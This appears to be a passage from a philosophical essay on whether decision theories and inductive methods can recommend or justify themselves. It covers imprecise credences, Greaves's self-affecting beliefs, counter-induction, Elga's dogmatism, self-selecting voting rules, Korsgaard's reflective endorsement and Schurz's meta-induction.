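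Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he can't have both. They use a slightly more general version of a 2012 theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which says that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule. The theorem assumes that inaccuracy is a single number that depends only on the belief and the truth, and that very similar beliefs have very similar scores.

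A simple case shows where the difficulty comes from. Let squared error be the penalty for precise credences, so that a credence of 0.5 incurs 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. Now suppose that the imprecise state covering everything from 0.2 to 0.8 also incurs the same penalty, *v*, in both cases:

- If *v* is more than 0.25, a credence of 0.5 is more accurate than the imprecise state, whatever the truth.
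- If *v* is exactly 0.25, the two are equally accurate, whatever the truth, so the imprecise state cannot be the only one that its holder considers best.
- If *v* is less than 0.25, someone with a credence of 0.5 expects the imprecise state to be more accurate than her own, so 0.5 is modest.

No value of *v* makes both states strictly immodest. The same problem arises if the imprecise state's penalty depends on whether the claim is true, though perhaps with a precise credence other than 0.5.

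Miriam Schoenfield (2017) argued in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that, given some plausible conditions on measures of accuracy, people who care only about accuracy must deny that evidence ever requires anyone to have imprecise credences. She thought they would even have trouble explaining why imprecise credences are permitted.

In response to the theorem, Joyce would rather give up the assumption that a single number can measure the inaccuracy of an imprecise belief. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb take the theorem as another reason to reject imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep both the single-number measure and imprecise beliefs, but give up *strict* immodesty. On their "mildly immodest" proposal, a rational person must count her own state of belief as rational but may count others as rational too.

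They point out that strict immodesty is very demanding even for precise credences. If Jules has a credence of 0.9 in rain and Jim has 0.901, each must regard the other's credence as irrational on grounds of accuracy. Mild immodesty lets them be more tolerant. It is also closer to the ordinary standard for decision theories, which may permit more than one option.

The milder condition removes the contradiction but does not answer Schoenfield's question. If a precise credence is at least as accurate as an imprecise one whatever the truth is, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the imprecise one. Someone who thinks that the evidence about the urn *requires* an imprecise belief needs a reason other than accuracy, perhaps that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence.

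### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Schervish's theorem, as Levinstein presents it, assumes that a person's credence has no effect on what it is about. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves examines cases where this assumption fails.

In one example, a woman's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems unsure of herself, and she can't hide her confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is *x*, her chance of getting it is 1 − *x*. Her expected squared error is then (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³, which is lowest when *x* is 0.5. This is also the only credence that matches the chance it produces, so with any other she could work out that she should be more or less confident.

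In another case, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is *x*, his chance of success is also *x*. Once he has adopted a credence, it matches his chance, so squared error gives him no reason to prefer another, provided he treats the chance as fixed. But before he adopts one, his expected squared error for adopting *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0 for a credence of 0 or 1. A strictly proper score thus guarantees that he will approve of his credence after he has adopted it, but not that it was the best one to adopt. Similarly, CDT recommends itself in Newcomb's problem after the predictor's scan but not before.

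Greaves's most difficult case involves Emily, who can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. More children are in a nearby summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them has a 0.5 chance of coming out if she is certain that there is a child in front of her, and they will all come out if she is certain that there isn't. Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse, and Emily adds up the squared errors of her beliefs about all eleven children.

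| Credence in the child she can see | Best credence in each of the others | Error about the child she can see | Expected error about the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily expects to be more accurate overall if she denies what she can see, but few people would call that denial rational. Greaves found that a variant of causal decision theory, applied to the choice of credences, gives sensible answers in most of the puzzles she considers. But she found no theory of this kind that agrees with our ordinary judgements in cases like Emily's.

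Lewis's argument about stable trust seems to imply that Emily should change her mind, because she wants to be accurate and can see that different beliefs would be more accurate. One can resist this conclusion by restricting his argument to cases where a person's beliefs do not affect the facts, much as Pettigrew and his colleagues exclude Newcomb's problem from their argument about conflicting advice. Parfit's distinction then applies to beliefs after all, since the method of trusting her eyes may be right about what Emily should believe, even though abandoning it would make her beliefs more accurate.

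## Rules that recommend themselves for trivial reasons

Lewis warned that even a fortune-teller can ask her crystal ball about crystal balls. A bad decision theory can likewise recommend itself, and such a theory is easy to construct.

### Permitting everything

Pettigrew's example is the rule that every available option is rational. By the definitions in his 2025 lecture, this rule is even strongly self-recommending, because every picking strategy selects only options that the rule permits, and the rule permits adopting any of those strategies. It also permits adopting any other theory, including one that always prescribes the worst option.

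A theory that rules out very little is unlikely to rule itself out. Pettigrew therefore finds it surprising that expected utility theory, which is strict, passes the test of self-recommendation, while Global Dominance, which is lenient, sometimes fails it. Expected utility theory forbids almost every strategy that departs from it, so leniency cannot explain why it passes.

Global Dominance can fail to recommend itself because leniency has two opposite effects. A lenient theory forbids a strategy only if some rival is much better, so it is less likely to forbid itself. But it also lets its followers pick poor options, which makes it easier for a rival to be much better. Pettigrew found that the second effect is stronger for an agent whose credences range from 0.1 to 0.9 and who breaks ties arbitrarily. The rule that permits everything doesn't forbid itself, but only because it forbids no strategy,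 however bad the results.

### A clause that protects the theory

Another way to pass is to add an exception. Take any decision theory T and define a new theory, T+, as follows:

- In ordinary decision problems, T+ permits whatever T permits.
- When the options are decision theories and T+ is one of them, T+ permits only T+.

T+ recommends itself by definition. It is also reflectively stable, because an agent who gets another chance to replace it will apply the same clause, whatever has happened in the meantime.

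The clause changes what the theory recommends but not how well its followers do. If Rhoda adds such a clause to Buchak's theory, then before she learns the price of her bet she must keep the theory, even though never buying would still be better by her ordinary standard. The loss can be much larger for a follower of CDT who adds the clause and expects Newcomb's predictor to scan her tonight. She keeps her theory and, by her own calculation, forgoes $979,000.

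Yudkowsky excludes agents who are too proud of their theory to give it up. This exclusion does not cover T+, because people who follow T+ may care only about money and still refuse to switch theories.

However, the clause covers only choices described as choices between theories. Rhoda would still tell a broker never to buy the bet, and the follower of CDT would still pay to have someone bind her to taking one box. Both would keep their theories while paying for arrangements that prevent them from following those theories. Extending the clause to all such arrangements would forbid many ordinary instructions to brokers, and T+ would no longer agree with T about everyday decisions.

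### Counter-induction

Max Black thought that an inductive rule could support itself without circularity. His rule lets one argue from "Most A's examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B" to "The next A will probably be B". The rule has usually led from true premises to true conclusions, so by the same rule it will probably do so next time. Black pointed out that this argument does not assume its conclusion as a premise. He uses the rule to draw the conclusion but does not state it as a premise.

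Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, replies that a fallacy can support itself in the same way. Affirming the consequent means arguing from "If P, then Q" and "Q" to "P". Consider this argument:

1. If affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black.
2. Coal is black.
3. Therefore, affirming the consequent is valid.

Logicians usually count a conditional as true if its second half is true, so both premises are true. The argument follows the rule, and its conclusion endorses the rule, but the argument gives nobody a reason to trust the rule.

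Counter-induction, which expects past patterns to fail, can also recommend itself as a way of making predictions. Suppose that standard induction has correctly predicted the weather on 90 of the last 100 days and counter-induction on the other 10. A simple counter-inductive method takes each method's future success rate to be one minus its past rate, so it expects counter-induction to succeed 90% of the time and induction 10%.

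| Method | Past success | Future success expected by induction | Future success expected by counter-induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Counter-induction | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Each method recommends itself, and counter-induction does so because it has failed so often. Skyrms discussed a system of this kind in his textbook *Choice and Chance*. Its followers justify their predictions by citing the failure of earlier predictions. They justify that argument by citing the failure of earlier arguments like it, and they can continue this way indefinitely.

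Black used a counter-inductive method for a different purpose, to answer defenders of induction who had praised it for being self-correcting. He objected that counter-induction also revises its estimates as evidence comes in. *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (Salmon 1957) notes that Black's version leads to contradictions but that consistent versions exist. The simple method above works only when there are two possible results. With three equally common colours of ball, it would give each a future frequency of 2/3, and these add up to 2 instead of 1.

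Salmon answers that induction corrects itself in a way that counter-induction does not. Suppose the proportion of rainy days approaches 70% in the long run. Someone who uses the observed proportion as her estimate will eventually get as close to 70% as she likes. The counter-inductive estimate will approach 30%, and more observations will not correct it. The two methods agree in the long run only if the true proportion is 50%.

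Salmon claims only that induction will succeed if any method can, and his argument does not prove that the proportion of rainy days will approach a stable value. If clairvoyants could predict the weather, for instance, we could learn this by induction from their record. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* (Pitts 2023) describes a later form of the argument that applies induction to the track records of predictive methods.

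Salmon's argument relies on Herbert Feigl's distinction between two kinds of justification. Validating a rule means deriving it from rules one already accepts, and vindicating it means showing that it suits one's aims. Followers of counter-induction can copy Black's argument but not Salmon's, because Salmon does not use induction to show that induction suits the aim of prediction.

### Elga's argument for dogmatism

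Elga argues that every fundamental method has to endorse itself. His argument appears in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, a chapter of *Disagreement*, edited by Feldman and Warfield (2010). He begins with conciliatory views, on which people should become less confident of a belief when they learn that someone whose judgement they respect disagrees. People also disagree about conciliatory views, so anyone who holds one should sometimes become less confident of it. Elga thinks this makes such views incoherent, and he gives a general argument about methods of forming beliefs:

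1. If someone sees lightning and then a rainbow, method M prescribes one state of belief and method N prescribes another. Nobody can be in both.
2. M also prescribes switching to N after seeing lightning.
3. Someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow therefore cannot follow all of M's advice.

Merely losing some confidence in M does not avoid the problem. Someone who is less sure of M should respond differently to later evidence, so she will again follow a method that conflicts with M.

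Elga calls a method fundamental if no other method governs or evaluates its use. He concludes that, to be consistent, such a method must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". A conciliatory view should therefore make an exception for disagreement about itself. To show that the exception is not arbitrary, he imagines a reader complaining that a consumer magazine has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can answer that, having recommended certain toasters, they cannot consistently say that a magazine with contrary recommendations gives better advice.

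One could make M's advice consistent by treating the second instruction as cancelling the first. The full method would then be to follow M until one sees lightning and N afterwards. But this combined method never recommends a competitor over itself, so the reply supports Elga's conclusion. Any method that includes instructions for switching to another can be described as a larger method that never changes.

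In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) argues that the contradiction Elga finds in conciliatory views arises only if doubts about a rule should weaken its influence on one's other beliefs. In his example, a philosopher lowers her credence in a theory of justification from 0.9 to 0.52 when she learns that many of her colleagues reject it. Many of them also reject the conciliatory view she followed in doing so, and she comes to doubt that view too. She can still follow it by keeping her credence at 0.52. But Christensen accepts some principle like the one Elga needs, because people who conciliate do so out of doubt about how well they have reasoned. He therefore doesn't think this reply is enough to save conciliatory views.

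His second objection is that Elga's argument would rule out even very modest humility. Suppose someone thinks about a complicated question for ten minutes and reaches an answer. She then learns that many people, most of them smarter than her, have thought about it for a long time and independently concluded that her answer is wrong. She should surely become less confident. But the same people might also reject the principle that requires this, and Elga's argument would then count against that principle too.

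Elga's exception also requires people to be certain of a disputed philosophical claim. Someone who accepts the exception has reached it by the same fallible reasoning she uses for other philosophical questions. To remain certain while better philosophers disagree, she must think either that she is unusually reliable on this one topic or that she has been lucky, and Christensen finds both hard to justify.

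He suggests instead that two good ideals sometimes conflict. The first is that people should take account of evidence that they have reasoned badly, and the second is that their beliefs should fit their judgements about what it is rational to believe. Even a rule that gave the best response to every possible situation might tell its followers to doubt it somewhat, because anyone who formulated it would know how controversial it was. Its followers would then fall short of one ideal whatever they did.

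This proposal makes it harder to give a simple theory of rational belief. For example, someone who hears from an expert logician that her proof is faulty may have to lower her credence in a logical truth, which violates the laws of probability. But that seems easier to accept than certainty about a disputed rule.

Elga concludes that a fundamental method must never recommend a competitor and that its followers must be certain it is correct. Christensen's objections apply mainly to the second requirement. If the first is right, self-endorsement is a matter of consistency, and bad methods can be as consistent as good ones. The test can therefore rule out a method, but passing it shows only that the method doesn't contradict itself.

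Even so, a theory may pass without making an exception for itself. The magazine's editors would have to rank their own magazine first whatever they thought of its testing. Expected utility theory applies the same calculation to decision theories as to medicines, so it needs no special clause to pass. When Rhoda makes the same kind of comparison, the result goes against Buchak's theory.

### Voting rules that choose voting rules

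Economists have studied a similar test for committees that vote on how to vote. Suppose nine people must choose among options *x*, *y* and *z*.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| 2 | *z* | *y* | *x* |

Plurality rule picks *x*, the option with the most first choices. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so *y* wins with 12 points to 8 for *x* and 7 for *z*. If the committee uses plurality rule to choose between these two rules, the five people who prefer *y* to *x* will vote for the Borda count, so plurality rule selects the Borda count over itself.

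In 2000 Semih Koray asked which rules never do this. He considered rules that select exactly one option from any finite set, and assumed that voters rank rules only by the options those rules would select. A rule is universally self-selective if it selects itself whatever the voters' preferences are and whatever finite set of neutral rivals it faces. When several rules would select the same option, it need only select itself under some way of breaking the voters' ties between them. Koray imposed two further conditions:

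- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all options alike, whatever they are called.
- *Unanimity*: if every voter ranks the same option first, the rule selects it.

He proved that a rule with both properties is universally self-selective only if it is a dictatorship, which always selects one particular voter's favourite. A dictatorship passes because it always gives the dictator his favourite option, so he likes no other rule better.

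Unanimity and neutrality exclude other rules that recommend themselves for trivial reasons. Without unanimity, a rule that always selected one voter's *least* favourite option would also recommend itself, since no rule is worse for that voter. Neutrality excludes a clause that protects the rule from replacement, because a neutral rule cannot treat itself differently from other options.

Koray and Arkadii Slinko showed in 2008 that the result depends on which rival rules are allowed. If a constitution first excludes inefficient rules, which sometimes select an option when everyone prefers another, some rules other than dictatorships select themselves. Mostafa Diss and Vincent Merlin studied a weaker requirement in 2010, under which a set of rules is stable if at least one of them selects itself. They calculated how often a set containing plurality rule, the Borda count and a rule that selects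 the option with the fewest last places is stable. In large committees with random preferences over three candidates, it usually is, but not always.

In Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson's 2004 model of majority rules, a committee votes on whether to replace the status quo with a proposal, and a rule specifies how many votes the proposal needs. Each member knows how likely every member is to support a proposal, and their votes are statistically independent. A member gains 1 if the decision goes her way and 0 otherwise. A rule that requires *s* votes is self-stable if there is no other rule that at least *s* members strictly prefer to it.

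Raising the requirement from *s* votes to *s* + 1 changes the outcome only when exactly *s* members support a proposal. A member therefore favours the change if, in that case, she is more likely to be an opponent than a supporter. Suppose that, in a committee of five, three members each support a proposal with probability 2/3, a fourth with probability 1/2 and the fifth with probability 1/3.

| Votes required | Rule that would replace it | Members who prefer the replacement |
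|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 votes | All five |
| 2 | 3 votes | The fourth and fifth |
| 3 | 2 votes | The first three |
| 4 | 3 votes | The first four |
| 5 | 4 votes | All five |

This committee has no self-stable rule because every rule has enough opponents to vote it out. A dictatorship, however, is trivially self-selecting.

Barberà and Jackson also considered constitutions that require one number of votes for ordinary decisions and another for changing the voting rule. If this committee needs two votes to pass a proposal but three to change the rule, the arrangement is stable because at most two members prefer any given alternative. A separate amendment rule resembles the protective clause, but a large enough group can still make changes, whereas if nobody could amend the constitution, every voting rule would be stable.

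### Possible repairs

A stronger test requires a theory to recommend itself *uniquely*, by forbidding every rival that might lead to a different choice. This excludes the rule that permits everything, and it excludes Maximin on Pettigrew's wide range of decisions. T+, the theory with the protective clause, still passes because it forbids all its rivals. The requirement may also be too strong. If rationality allows people to follow any of several theories, a correct theory could permit its rivals and so fail the test.

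We could instead require a theory to recommend itself from *many perspectives*. This excludes theories that pass only by coincidence, such as Rhoda's, which recommends itself for her bet at one exceptional credence but not at others. It also seems to exclude counter-induction. If counter-induction had been right on 90 of the last 100 days, someone using it would expect it to be right only 10% of the time, so it would recommend standard induction.

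If counter-induction had worked better than standard induction so far, standard induction would recommend switching to it. A defender of induction can reply that someone who switches for this reason is still reasoning inductively about methods. But someone who gives up counter-induction for standard induction because standard induction has worked worse can say that she is still reasoning counter-inductively. Requiring a method to recommend itself therefore excludes both methods or neither, depending on whether we count this reasoning about methods. Salmon's argument about long-run frequencies separates them better.

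A third requirement is that a theory judge decision theories by its *ordinary standard*. To check this, one can replace each theory being judged with an ordinary gamble that has the same probabilities and utilities. If the recommendation changes, the judging theory was using a special standard. With the protective clause, Rhoda keeps her own strategy, but she would decline an ordinary gamble with the same probabilities and utilities. The requirement therefore excludes the clause. It doesn't exclude the rule that permits everything, because that rule treats theories and gambles alike.

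| Rule | Recommends itself uniquely? | From many perspectives? | By its ordinary standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buchak's theory with a protective clause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counter-induction with a poor record | Yes | Only at the higher level | Yes |
| Minimise expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximise the expected square root of utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
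| Maximise expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule of minimising expected utility meets all three requirements when the agent's choices are independent of the state of the world. The proof is the same as for expected utility theory, with "highest" changed to "lowest". One could exclude the rule by requiring that a theory never permit an option that is worse than another in every state, but that requirement is a direct judgement about which choices are rational and doesn't depend on what the theory recommends about itself.

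The rule that maximises the expected square root of utility would still pass. It never permits an option worse in every state, and the proof works for it too. Yet it disagrees with expected utility theory about the patient with two possible illnesses. It prescribes medicine 1, because the expected square root is (0.4 × √9) + (0.6 × √3), or about 2.24, for medicine 1 and 0.6 × √10, or about 1.90, for medicine 2.

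If utilities merely describe which gambles a person prefers, a patient who follows this rule is maximising expected utility with different utilities. But if they measure how much she values each result, as they do in Pettigrew's example, this rule and expected utility maximisation recommend different choices for the same ends. Each recommends itself, so choosing between them requires some other argument.

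## Whether surviving reflection is evidence that a theory is correct

Maximising expected utility and maximising the expected square root of utility recommend different choices for the patient, so at most one of them is correct. Since both recommend themselves, passing the test doesn't prove that a theory is correct, but it could still be evidence. Some philosophers go further and think that a way of judging gets its authority from surviving this kind of reflection.

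### Hume's test

Korsgaard (1992) asks in *The Sources of Normativity* what justifies the claims that morality makes on people. Explaining why people have moral beliefs is not enough to justify those claims, because some explanations would undermine the beliefs. Bernard Mandeville, for example, wrote ironically in the eighteenth century that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line. Anyone who believed this would wonder why she should give up what she most wants in order to be virtuous. Morality passes the test of reflective endorsement if people who know the true explanation of their moral beliefs still find reason to live by them.

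Korsgaard finds a more specific test in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. She uses "faculty" for any mental operation that produces judgements, such as the understanding, which produces beliefs, or the moral sense, which produces approval and disapproval. On this test, a faculty's judgements have authority if people reach a favourable verdict when they apply the faculty to its own workings.

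Hume thought that the understanding does not survive reflection on itself, because the longer people reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confident they become of anything. He thought that the moral sense does survive, because moral approval comes from sympathy with the people affected by someone's character, and people who reflect on sympathy approve of it too.

Korsgaard believes that Hume got this idea from Francis Hutcheson, who had considered an objection to it. We would deplore a moral sense that approved of malice, and we are glad that ours approves of benevolence, but this gladness seems trivial if it comes from the same moral sense. Hutcheson replied that people can judge the moral sense only from the points of view they have, which are the moral sense itself, benevolence and self-interest. Nobody can step outside all of these and still ask whether something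 is good. Similarly, we can check our beliefs against the world only by forming more beliefs.

Hutcheson's reply suggests a harder test than self-approval, which is whether a moral sense is also approved of from other points of view. A moral sense that approved of malice might approve of itself, but benevolent people would condemn it, and so would most people who thought about their own interests. Korsgaard argues that our actual moral sense passes from every point of view. The hardest case is Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats only when he can profit without damaging the general practice of justice. Hume answers that the knave loses his peace of mind and his satisfaction with himself. This answer looks circular, because only someone who already valued honesty would miss these things. Korsgaard points out that, in Hume's psychology, people catch each other's feelings. So unless the knave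 is very hardened, knowing that others would hate him if they found out will make him dislike himself, whatever he thinks of justice.

If morality survives reflection from every point of view that people have, nobody can state an intelligible challenge to it. Korsgaard thinks this comes very close to the unconditional justification that moral realists want, though she goes on to defend a Kantian theory of her own.

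This is the best case for giving self-endorsement more weight than Pettigrew does, but it is hard to apply to decision theories. Hume denied that moral facts exist independently of human feeling, so he was not using self-approval as evidence of such facts. Someone who took the same view of rational choice could say that each of the two rules for the patient has authority over the people who follow it, but would then be giving up the idea that one rule is correct and the other mistaken.

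Hume was also examining a faculty that he thought nearly everyone shares, whereas decision theories have rivals, and each can be challenged from the others' points of view. To be beyond challenge in Korsgaard's sense, a theory would have to do well by its rivals' standards as well as its own. Expected utility theory does this to some extent. Maximin permits adopting it for the wide range of decisions Pettigrew considers. The risk-seeking followers of Buchak's theory that he considers prefer it to their own versions, but the risk-averse ones do not.

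### Using a principle to examine itself

In the work on functional decision theory, Yudkowsky treats an agent's wish for a different theory as a serious fault. But in his July 2008 essay *My Kind of Reflection*, he does not treat reflective consistency as a goal or as "a special warrant of trustworthiness". Five accurate maps of a city will agree, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it, so agreement alone does not show that maps are accurate. An agent that keeps rewriting itself to achieve its goals will become consistent as a side effect, just as a person's maps fit together better as she improves them.

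Yudkowsky still thinks people should use their principles to examine those same principles. He gives two reasons:

- A person who thinks that induction works should use it on every question, including questions about induction, because otherwise she would be ignoring information she has.
- A self-modifying AI should reason about its own transistors as it would about transistors anywhere else. When it considers rewriting the code that performs induction, it needs no special rule against using induction.

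He expects this kind of examination to improve the principles. For instance, a thunder god intuitively seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. After learning more about how the world works, scientists concluded that the equations are simpler and tried to define simplicity mathematically. They used their existing preference for simple theories throughout, but ended up with a different understanding of simplicity.

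Five maps that agree are good evidence about a city if five people surveyed it separately. Korsgaard describes a similar idea from Bernard Williams. Suppose creatures on Jupiter hear the sky hum where humans see blue. If both perceptions turn out to correspond to the same wavelength of light, each supports the other, and the theory of light also explains why colour vision can teach us about the world. Williams doubted that ethics could have this kind of support.

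When a decision theory recommends itself, the support comes from only one source. CDT and EDT both recommend adopting a one-boxing theory before Newcomb's predictor scans the agent, but their agreement adds little independent evidence because the two theories make the same calculation at that stage.

### How much passing should raise one's confidence

A short calculation makes the dispute more precise. Let *h* be the probability that a theory is correct before anyone tests it. Let *c* be the probability that it passes if it is correct, and *f* the probability that it passes if it is incorrect. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it is correct after it passes is

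*hc* ÷ (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Suppose, as Pettigrew argues, that a correct theory always passes, so that *c* = 1. Let *h* be 0.2.

| Share of incorrect theories that pass | Probability of being correct after passing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.83 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that passing can be strong evidence that a theory is correct if few incorrect theories pass. In *Self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew describes self-recommendation as a coherence test, which a theory can pass without being rational. Passing can still be some evidence of correctness if some incorrect theories are incoherent.

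Parfit would not accept that *c* = 1, since he thinks a correct theory may be self-effacing. Suppose instead that 60% of correct theories pass and 30% of incorrect ones do. Passing then raises the probability that a theory is correct from 0.2 to about 0.33, and failing lowers it to about 0.13 without refuting the theory. If correct and incorrect theories pass equally often, the result is not evidence either way. If correct theories pass less often than incorrect ones, passing is evidence against a theory.

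The share of incorrect theories that pass also depends on which ones are on the list. Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of five theories is correct and gives each a probability of 0.2:

- expected utility theory
- the rule of maximising the expected square root of utility
- Maximin
- Buchak's theory with exponent 0.5
- Buchak's theory with exponent 2

Both versions of Buchak's theory fail on Pettigrew's range of two-option choices, and the other three theories pass. If a correct theory must pass, each of the three now has a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities rise only because two competitors are ruled out, and the odds among the three stay the same.

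The calculation also assumes that the result of the test is new information. Whether a theory recommends itself in a given situation is a mathematical question, so someone who already knows the proof should have taken it into account when she set *h*, and she should not raise her confidence again when she rereads it.

Surviving reflection is only weak evidence for a theory that someone designed to survive it. Suppose there are 100 candidate theories, exactly one of which is correct, and 40 survive reflection, including the correct one. A theory picked at random from all 100 has a 1% chance of being correct. If a designer picks at random from only the 40 that survive, her theory has a 2.5% chance. Restricting the search raises the chance, but testing the theory afterwards doesn't raise it further, because the theory was certain to pass.

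A designer who picks one of the 100 and adds a clause requiring its followers to keep it does not gain even that much, because her theory passes the test but is no more likely than before to be right about medicines or bets. An updateless theory is more like the first designer's, because it endorses itself by the same rule that governs its ordinary choices. Its supporters can say they had good reason to look for a theory with this property, but they cannot count its passing the test as a further success.

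### When a method can support itself

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, also from July 2008, Yudkowsky asks why he believes that the Sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but that is a reason only if the future will be like the past. He could appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, but its past success doesn't yet show that it will work tomorrow.

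Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, quote another of his examples. The hypothesis that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops fits all the evidence up to that date. It is more complicated than the hypothesis that the razor always works, but only someone who already trusts the razor will reject it for that reason.

Yudkowsky accepts some reasoning of this kind. He argues that induction can help to answer *whether* induction works, but that "because induction works" would be a circular answer to *why* it works. He also thinks that a justification that includes reasoning about one's own methods differs from ordinary circular logic, but he admits in *My Kind of Reflection* that he has not worked out exactly how.

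His distinction does not separate induction from counter-induction, since followers of counter-induction also defend it by reasoning about their own methods. Another suggestion is that a method may support itself if it could have failed. This condition is certainly necessary, because if a method passes whatever happens, *c* and *f* are both 1, and passing is not evidence that the method is correct.

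But a theory's passing isn't evidence that it is correct just because it could have failed. Counter-induction could have failed, and it passes only because its past predictions have mostly been wrong. Anyone who thinks a good record is a sign of a good method must therefore count its passing as evidence *against* it. Followers of counter-induction count it as evidence in favour, because they think a bad record is a good sign. The two sides assign different values to *c* and *f*, and the calculation cannot show whose are right.

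A method's support for itself is therefore of little use to someone who has not yet decided whether to trust it, but it can still help someone who already does. An accountant who adds a column of figures twice by the same procedure may catch a slip, although she won't discover that the procedure is wrong. Yudkowsky has this kind of use in mind when he distinguishes defending one's philosophy to a questioner from trying to get as close to the truth as possible. He recommends examining Occam's razor to apply it better, or because one is worried that it might be wrong, and not to satisfy a critic.

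This is a good defence of self-examination, but it gives the critic no reason to change her mind. When Pettigrew and Buchak disagree about risk, each is trying to convince people who don't already accept their theory, so each needs a further argument.

### Meta-induction

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) defends induction without using induction to support itself. Schurz agrees with Salmon that justifying induction by its past success is circular. Nobody can prove in advance that induction will be reliable either, because the world might become so chaotic that no method succeeds. Schurz aims to prove only that one method will do nearly as well as any other available method.

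Hans Reichenbach argued in 1949 that induction is the best way to make successful predictions, but he could not exclude the possibility that a clairvoyant would do better. Schurz avoids the problem by applying induction to methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist looks at the predictions and past records of every method she has access to, including those of any clairvoyants.

Copying the method with the best record does not always work. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain and another always predicts a dry day, and the weather alternates, starting with a dry day. Someone who copies whichever forecaster has the better record, and copies the first when they are tied, will be wrong every day, even though each forecaster is right half the time.

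Schurz's meta-inductivist instead averages the predictions, giving more weight to more successful methods. Each prediction is a number from 0 to 1, and its score is 1 minus its loss, for instance 1 minus its distance from the truth. After *n* rounds with *m* methods, method *i* has the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(η × *S*ᵢ), where η = √(8 ln *m* ÷ (*n* + 1))

and *S*ᵢ is its total score so far. With the two weather forecasters, her predictions stay fairly close to 0.5, so her average score approaches one half, the same as theirs.

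The general theorem covers every possible sequence of events, even if some methods are trying to deceive her. It requires a convex measure of loss, which means that a weighted average of two predictions never loses more than the same weighted average of their losses. Her average score then falls short of the best method's by at most

1.77 × √(ln *m* ÷ *n*).

With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000.

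Schurz then justifies ordinary induction in two steps. First, the theorem supports meta-induction without assuming anything about the future. Second, inductive methods have so far predicted events more successfully than the available alternatives, so meta-induction favours continuing to use them. Someone who follows counter-induction can check the theorem, but she has no similar theorem for her own method.

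This escapes the circle that Salmon described, but the theorem only compares average scores over many rounds and does not guarantee that the next prediction will be good. If every available method starts to fail tomorrow, the meta-inductivist will fail with them. She also has to care about doing nearly as well as the best method in every possible world. Someone who maximises expected utility might prefer a method with no such guarantee if she thought it likely to do better in the actual world. Moving from the theorem to using the method therefore already involves a view about how to choose means to one's ends.

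Clifton and DiGiovanni describe two practical limits of results of this kind. The results require that people can observe how well their methods have done, which is impossible if their goals concern the very distant future. People also need many chances to try again, so the results don't help with irreversible mistakes.

Schurz extends meta-induction to choices among actions by treating a choice as a prediction that the chosen action will be the most successful. One could then try to compare decision theories by their past success, without using any theory to evaluate itself. This seems promising for choices of medicine, at least if people agree on how to measure success.

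Newcomb's problem is harder. Two-boxing scores higher if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, while one-boxing scores higher if we count what each theory's followers actually receive. The theorem does not show how to assign scores, so causal decision theorists and their critics would have the same dispute about the scoring. A meta-inductivist also cannot average her choices when she must choose one action. She can choose at random, using the weights as probabilities, but the guarantee then holds only if events are independent of her random choices. Alternatively, a group of meta-inductivists can make choices that together approximate the weights, but the guarantee then covers the group's average success, not each member's.

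### Reasons for acts

Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that any measure of success can settle which norms to follow. The measures they consider are avoiding guaranteed losses, doing well in the long run, having done well in the past, and agreeing with intuitions about particular cases. On their view, each of these either leaves open a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or depends on further principles, such as Occam's razor. People accept those principles because they find them compelling on reflection, not because they have independent proof that following them leads to success.

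One way to apply this idea to decision theory is to compare a theory's verdict on itself with a judgement about a particular act. Judging that one ought to take a medicine means judging that there are decisive reasons to take it, but the judgement is not itself one of those reasons, however strongly one feels it. Likewise, a theory's verdict that it should be adopted is not itself a reason to adopt it. Expected utility theory recommends its own adoption because adopting it has the highest expected utility. If that is a good reason for choosing something, it already supports the theory's ordinary advice, and if it is not, it does not become one when the option is a decision theory.

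This argument explains why passing the test adds so little support for a theory, and it also counts against rejecting a theory for failing it. The investor's theory prescribes the risky stock once she knows she has the choice. Learning that it would have prescribed different instructions to her broker does not show her what is wrong with the risky stock. Pettigrew could answer that the conflict still shows a fault in how the theory weighs her reasons, since only her chance of getting £5 million has changed. That answer is convincing only if this change is not itself a reason to choose differently, and Buchak and her critics disagree about whether it is.

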